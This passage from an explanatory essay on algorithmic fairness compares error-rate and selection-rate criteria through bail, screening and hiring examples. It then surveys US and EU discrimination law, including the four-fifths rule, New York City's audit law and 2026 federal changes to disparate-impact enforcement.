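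Long answers that a calibrated score and one cutoff produce this pattern without ill will, and that equal FPRs would require a judge to release Black defendants at risk levels where the judge detains white defendants. Suppose officials used the same scores to give money to people at high risk of rearrest. Equal FPRs would then require a higher cutoff for Black recipients. Long thinks equalizing FPRs gives a sensible result for detention only by coincidence. The better reasons to detain fewer Black defendants are that arrest records may overstate their offending, and that detention may do more damage to Black defendants and their communities.

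The FPR is also easy to lower in harmful ways. ProPublica counted 805 false positives among 1,795 Black defendants who were not rearrested. If the police had arrested another 1,630 Black residents for trivial offences, and all of them had received low scores and not been rearrested, the FPR would have fallen to the white rate of 23.5%. All 805 would still have been labelled higher-risk, and 1,630 more people would have had an arrest record. The positive-prediction rate would have fallen too. Neither criterion covers how people come before the court, a gap Mitchell and colleagues stress.

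Nobody knows how much of the 12-point base-rate gap is real. If both races reoffended equally often, the police would have to catch white reoffenders about three quarters as often as Black ones to produce these figures. Even a real gap might have unjust causes. Detention also harms people whether or not the prediction was right, since a "true positive" here is somebody who would have been arrested again, and pretrial defendants have not been convicted. The unequal share of higher-risk labels is therefore a burden even when the labels are correct. Long adds that if many innocent people in one community are detained, the damage may compound, which would be a reason for a higher cutoff there.

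Other options may matter more than the choice of criterion. Mitchell and colleagues list alternatives that a choice between release and detention leaves out: text-message reminders of court dates, help with transport and money for childcare. Long thinks abolishing pretrial detention is probably the fairest course in most cases.

#### Screening for disease

Suppose a disease affects 4% of one group and 1% of another. In both groups, a screening test detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people.

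| Per 10,000 people screened | Higher prevalence | Lower prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 400 | 100 |
| Ill, and test positive | 360 | 90 |
| Healthy, and test positive | 480 | 495 |
| All positive tests | 840 | 585 |
| Share of positive tests that are correct | 43% | 15% |

The test satisfies equalized odds. Statistical parity would require either withholding 255 positive results from the sicker group or giving 255 more to the other group, at least 245 of them to healthy people. Neither change would benefit anyone. The higher prevalence may well be unjust, if poverty or pollution caused it, but the remedy is to prevent and treat the disease.

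Equalized odds isn't obviously right here either. A doctor who offers a follow-up scan whenever a patient's chance of illness is above 20% should take the patient's group into account, because the same borderline result points to a higher chance of illness where the disease is more common. The higher-prevalence group would then have a higher TPR and a higher FPR. Its members would have no reason to want the other group's test cutoff, so Long's argument works well here. The argument depends on accurate prevalence figures. If one group sees doctors less often, its recorded prevalence will be too low, and a cutoff based on that figure would miss more of the group's cases.

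## Does discrimination law compare positive-prediction rates or error rates?

Discrimination law in the US and Europe usually starts from positive-prediction rates, which employment lawyers call selection rates. A large gap between groups obliges the decision maker to justify the practice behind it, but doesn't decide the case. Courts and regulators consider whether the practice predicts anything only after a gap has been shown, and they rarely compare error rates between groups directly.

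### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 four US agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. One was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. Under the Guidelines, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest rate for any group.

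Suppose an employer's test passes 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. The ratio of the pass rates is 42/60 = 0.70, so the test fails the four-fifths rule. It would have met the rule if 48 women had passed, while exact statistical parity would require 60.

The ratio also ignores sample size. If 20 men and 20 women apply and each person has a 50% chance of passing, the lower pass rate will, by chance alone, be less than four-fifths of the higher one about 46% of the time. With 10,000 applicants of each sex, pass rates of 50% and 47% would easily meet the rule, though a gap that size is very unlikely to be due to chance. Under the Guidelines, agencies may therefore discount large gaps in small samples and act on smaller gaps that are statistically and practically significant.

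A failed ratio leads to a three-step inquiry, which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel describes in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The person suing must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity.

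Two invented requirements show why the middle step matters. One is a minimum height for a job where height makes no difference. The other is a test for a skill that 60% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants have.

| | Minimum height | Skills test |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, men and women | 90% and 40% | 52% and 38% |
| Ratio | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| TPR, men and women | 90% and 40% | 80% and 80% |
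| FPR, men and women | 90% and 40% | 10% and 10% |

The height requirement and the skills test both fail the four-fifths rule. The height requirement also violates equalized odds, because when a requirement has no connection with ability, any gap in pass rates is also a gap in error rates. The skills test satisfies equalized odds, and the employer could probably defend it as job-related. The Supreme Court first recognized disparate-impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), which resembles the height case. The power company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well.

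The inquiry can miss a test that predicts performance in both groups but does it worse in one. If the skills test passed 80% of able men and only 50% of able women, it might still count as job-related. The Guidelines address a similar problem by describing a test as unfair when one group scores lower and the difference doesn't show up in job performance. Checking for this requires labels, but the check is part of validating a test, which comes after a difference in selection rates has raised concern.

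The law also doesn't let an employer offset a gap at one stage of selection with an opposite gap at a later stage. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written exam for promotion, and the state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that the final result was no defence to a claim about the exam. Statistical parity at the end of a process is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for complying with Title VII.

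The four-fifths rule conflicts with equalized odds less often than exact parity does. If two groups have the same error rates, the ratio of their selection rates is

(FPR + p(B) × J) / (FPR + p(A) × J)

where B is the group with the lower base rate. This is never smaller than p(B)/p(A), since adding the same false positives to both groups only brings their rates closer together. So if 50% of one group and at least 40% of the other are qualified, any test with equal error rates meets the rule. At the mortgage bank's point B, where the base rates were 33% and 10%, the ratio was 34/43.3, or 0.78, which narrowly fails.

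### A ratio and a difference can disagree

Fairness research mostly reports differences between rates, while the four-fifths rule is a ratio. Suppose an employer first screens applications and later makes offers.

| | Group A | Group B | Difference | Ratio | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the screen | 90% | 75% | 15 points | 0.83 | Met |
| Gets an offer | 10% | 7% | 3 points | 0.70 | Failed |

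The difference between the groups' rates is five times larger for the screen than for the offers, but the ratio between the rates is worse for the offers. The difference better measures how many people in every 100 applicants lose out, while the ratio better measures how much a person's chances depend on their group.

Ratios also depend on which outcome is counted. The screen rejects 10% of one group and 25% of the other, a ratio of 0.40, while the offer stage rejects 90% and 93%, a ratio of 0.97. The offer stage therefore looks closer to parity when rejections are counted, but the screen looks closer when selections are counted. Similarly, the toxicity filter flags 31% of comments about group A and 17% of those about group B, a ratio of 0.55, but it leaves up 69% and 83%, a ratio of 0.83. Exact parity avoids this problem because groups with equal rates of one outcome also have equal rates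 of the other.

A disparity can look larger or smaller depending on whether a court compares the people who meet a condition or the people it excludes. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice considered a British rule that only employees with two years' service could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition, and the court said these figures did not appear to show a considerably smaller share of women. The women's rate was 0.89 times the men's. The rule excluded 22.6% of men and 31.1% of women, so the men's exclusion rate was 0.73 times the women's.

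### Audit rules in New York City and the Netherlands

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. For a tool that selects or rejects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The employer must publish the ratios, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

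The city's audit doesn't require information about who would have been good at the job, so it can't detect unequal error rates. Using the median as the cutoff can also hide a gap in selection rates. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, and 55% of the first group and 45% of the second score above the median, a ratio of 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top tenth of candidates, it interviews about 12.2% of the first group and 7.8% of the second, a ratio of 0.64. Compliance may be a bigger problem than the formula. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) looked at 391 employers and found published audits for 18.

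The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights uses a similar comparison for risk profiles, which authorities use to choose people for fraud checks. Its representativity test compares a group's share of the people selected with its share of everyone the profile covers. If people with a migration background are 20% of benefit recipients and 35% of those selected for checks, they are over-represented. That raises a presumption of indirect discrimination, and the authority must then show that the profile serves a legitimate aim by suitable and necessary means. As Bargh and colleagues' diagrams showed, over-representation could come from different base rates, different error rates or both, so the outcome depends mainly on whether the authority can justify the profile.

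### Do past labels preserve past inequality?

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) argue in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* that EU law gives a reason to prefer comparing selection rates. They read the law as aiming at substantive equality, which means removing the effects of past disadvantage as well as treating people alike from now on. A criterion that takes past labels as given can work against that aim.

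Suppose managers used to hire 40% of men and 20% of equally good women, and a company trains a model to predict their decisions. A model that predicted those decisions perfectly would have a TPR of 100% and an FPR of zero for both sexes, so it would satisfy equalized odds while still hiring men at twice the rate of women. Wachter and colleagues call a criterion "bias preserving" if a perfect predictor of the labels always satisfies it, and "bias transforming" if it doesn't. Equalized odds and equal opportunity are bias preserving, and statistical parity is bias transforming. They argue that a company relying on a bias-preserving criterion may face a presumption of indirect discrimination and should expect to have to justify the choice, though they don't claim that such criteria are illegal.

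They favour a measure that compares groups within categories that could legitimately explain a gap, such as the type of job people applied for, so they don't insist on raw parity either. Someone still has to decide which categories are legitimate.

One objection to calling equalized odds "bias preserving" is that the classification depends on the formula and ignores what the label records. A model that copies a manager's old decisions differs from one that predicts whether a loan was repaid or a tumour was malignant, but equalized odds is classed the same way for both. Wachter and colleagues can answer that unequal wealth also affects who repays. That is true, but it doesn't show that the labels are wrong, and the argument becomes one about who should bear the burden of the inequality.

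*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) compares the assumptions behind fairness metrics with the reasoning of the EU's Court of Justice. It concludes that the law can't be reduced to a fixed series of tests. Judges weigh the context, the aim and the alternatives, so satisfying a metric can't establish compliance.

EU law also limits what a company can do to achieve parity. In *Kalanke* (1995), the court rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men wherever women were under-represented, but in *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a similar rule that allowed exceptions for individual men. An employer that used a different cutoff for each sex could therefore face a claim of direct discrimination, which is much harder to justify than indirect discrimination. Wachter and colleagues have the better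 argument when the labels are past human decisions, but their argument is much weaker when the labels record actual events.

### The US federal retreat

The US federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such enforcement low priority, and in December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money.

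The most important step came on June 9, 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, told the EEOC that its disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional. The office argued that the guidelines allow liability for effects alone, whatever the employer's likely intent, and so push employers to make decisions by race. It would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination, with three changes.

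- Employers need only show that a practice is a rational way of serving a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are presumed to be job-related.
- People who sue must show that the specific practice caused the gap, and that outside factors didn't.
- They must also prove that an alternative would work just as well and have less impact. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

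The Education Department followed in July, dropping its own Title VI provisions with immediate effect and no public comment, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). In August the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection regulator, announced that it would no longer bring disparate-impact claims in any context. A footnote in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* lists the four-fifths rule among "suspect methodologies". The commissioners voted 2–0 and agreed to loosen compliance obligations from three earlier cases involving car dealers, according to the FTC's press release. The agency will still pursue lenders that discriminate intentionally.

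The EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records, as Colvin (2026) reported on October 8 in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. Later that month, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the agency had sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines on hiring practices. The four-fifths rule is probably still in effect, because in June the Office of Legal Counsel described the Uniform Guidelines as still in effect, and no news outlet seems to have reported publication of the proposal by early December 2026.

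The government is also ending a rule that since 1966 has required companies with at least 100 employees to report the race and sex of their workers in ten broad job categories. The EEOC proposed the change in July, partly because it thought the reports might encourage discrimination (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*), and made it final on December 8 by a vote of 2–1 (NPR, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule*). The reports never showed who applied, so nobody could calculate selection rates from them, but they did help the agency decide where to look.

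### Quotas or needless barriers?

The main argument against comparing rates is that it tempts employers to hire by race until the ratio looks right. Almost every job requirement affects some groups more than others, and hiring by race would often be cheaper than defending the requirement. The Office of Legal Counsel counted 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study showing that a test predicts job performance. The Supreme Court worried about this temptation in *Wards Cove* (1989), where it refused to infer discrimination just from the different racial make-up of two kinds of job at Alaskan salmon canneries. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), it ruled that New Haven had discriminated by throwing out a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better.

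Defenders reply that the law forbids only unjustified gaps. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC until 2025, gives an example of what a rate comparison can find. A trucking company rejected women because of a test, with no evidence that the test was related to the job, although many of the women had already driven trucks successfully. Nobody had to prove that the company disliked women. Burrows expects the same problem with AI hiring tools, which can reject people for reasons even the employer can't explain. The National Women's Law Center (2026) adds that only Congress and the courts can change the law.

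Both effects are plausible, and their sizes depend on how hard it is to justify a practice. If the standard is very demanding, even an employer with a good test has a reason to balance its hiring numbers. If any plausible connection with the job is enough, a test that barely predicts performance and rejects far more women than men would probably survive, and there would be little point in measuring the ratio of their selection rates. The Guidelines already excuse a gap when the employer has validated the test, so the Office of Legal Counsel's description of them as a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate" depends heavily on its view that validation is too burdensome. The Office's own standard is much more lenient toward employers. A middle course would simplify the paperwork but still require evidence that the test works.

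### What the law still requires

Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII in 1991, and an agency can't repeal a statute, as American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* notes. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion binds only the EEOC, according to *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a briefing by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. The opinion leaves private lawsuits and state-law claims in place, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). An employer that stops checking its selection rates because federal agencies won't enforce disparate impact could still lose a lawsuit.

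Some states have gone further than Title VII. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. The FTC's statement doesn't override state or local law, and New York City's audits continue. In practice, though, workers now have to find and pay for the evidence themselves, which is hard when a rejected applicant sees only the decision in their own case.

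### Which comparison shows harm?

On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. The parents who sued say the county designed its admissions policy to admit more Black and Latino students at the expense of Asian Americans. They allege intentional discrimination rather than disparate impact, but lower courts dismissed their claim because of a comparison of rates.

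ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) describes a district that began considering the poverty levels at applicants' schools, after which the share of Asian American students admitted fell. The district later switched to a lottery for students who score high enough on standardized tests. Students at more affluent schools, where Asian American students are concentrated, need a higher score to enter the lottery. The appeals court found no harm because Asian American students still made up a larger share of those admitted than of applicants.

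Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 places, 300 of the applicants are Asian American, and a new policy reduces the number of Asian Americans admitted from 50 to 35.

| Comparison | Result | Harm to the group? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of places with share of applicants | 35% against 30% | No |
| Places before and after the change | 50, then 35 | Yes, 15 fewer |
| Chances of students with the same score | Lower at affluent schools | Yes, for many of its members |

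The appeals court used the first comparison, statistical parity with the applicant pool as the benchmark. On these figures, the district could take another five places from the group before its share of places fell to its share of applicants. The parents' lawyers object that under this benchmark a government "can set specific racial targets, hit them" and avoid any inquiry into its intent. The district replies that its policy is a colourblind lottery.

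Comparing students with the same score is closer to equalized odds, since it holds a measure of merit fixed, but a test score is not a true label. If students at poorer schools have had worse preparation, the same score from them may indicate more ability. Checking this would require knowing how rejected students would have done at the selective schools, which nobody observes.

The justices will decide whether people who say a race-neutral policy targeted them must show that it harmed their group disproportionately. If the parents win, the lawsuit can go ahead, but they will still have to prove that the district intended to discriminate.
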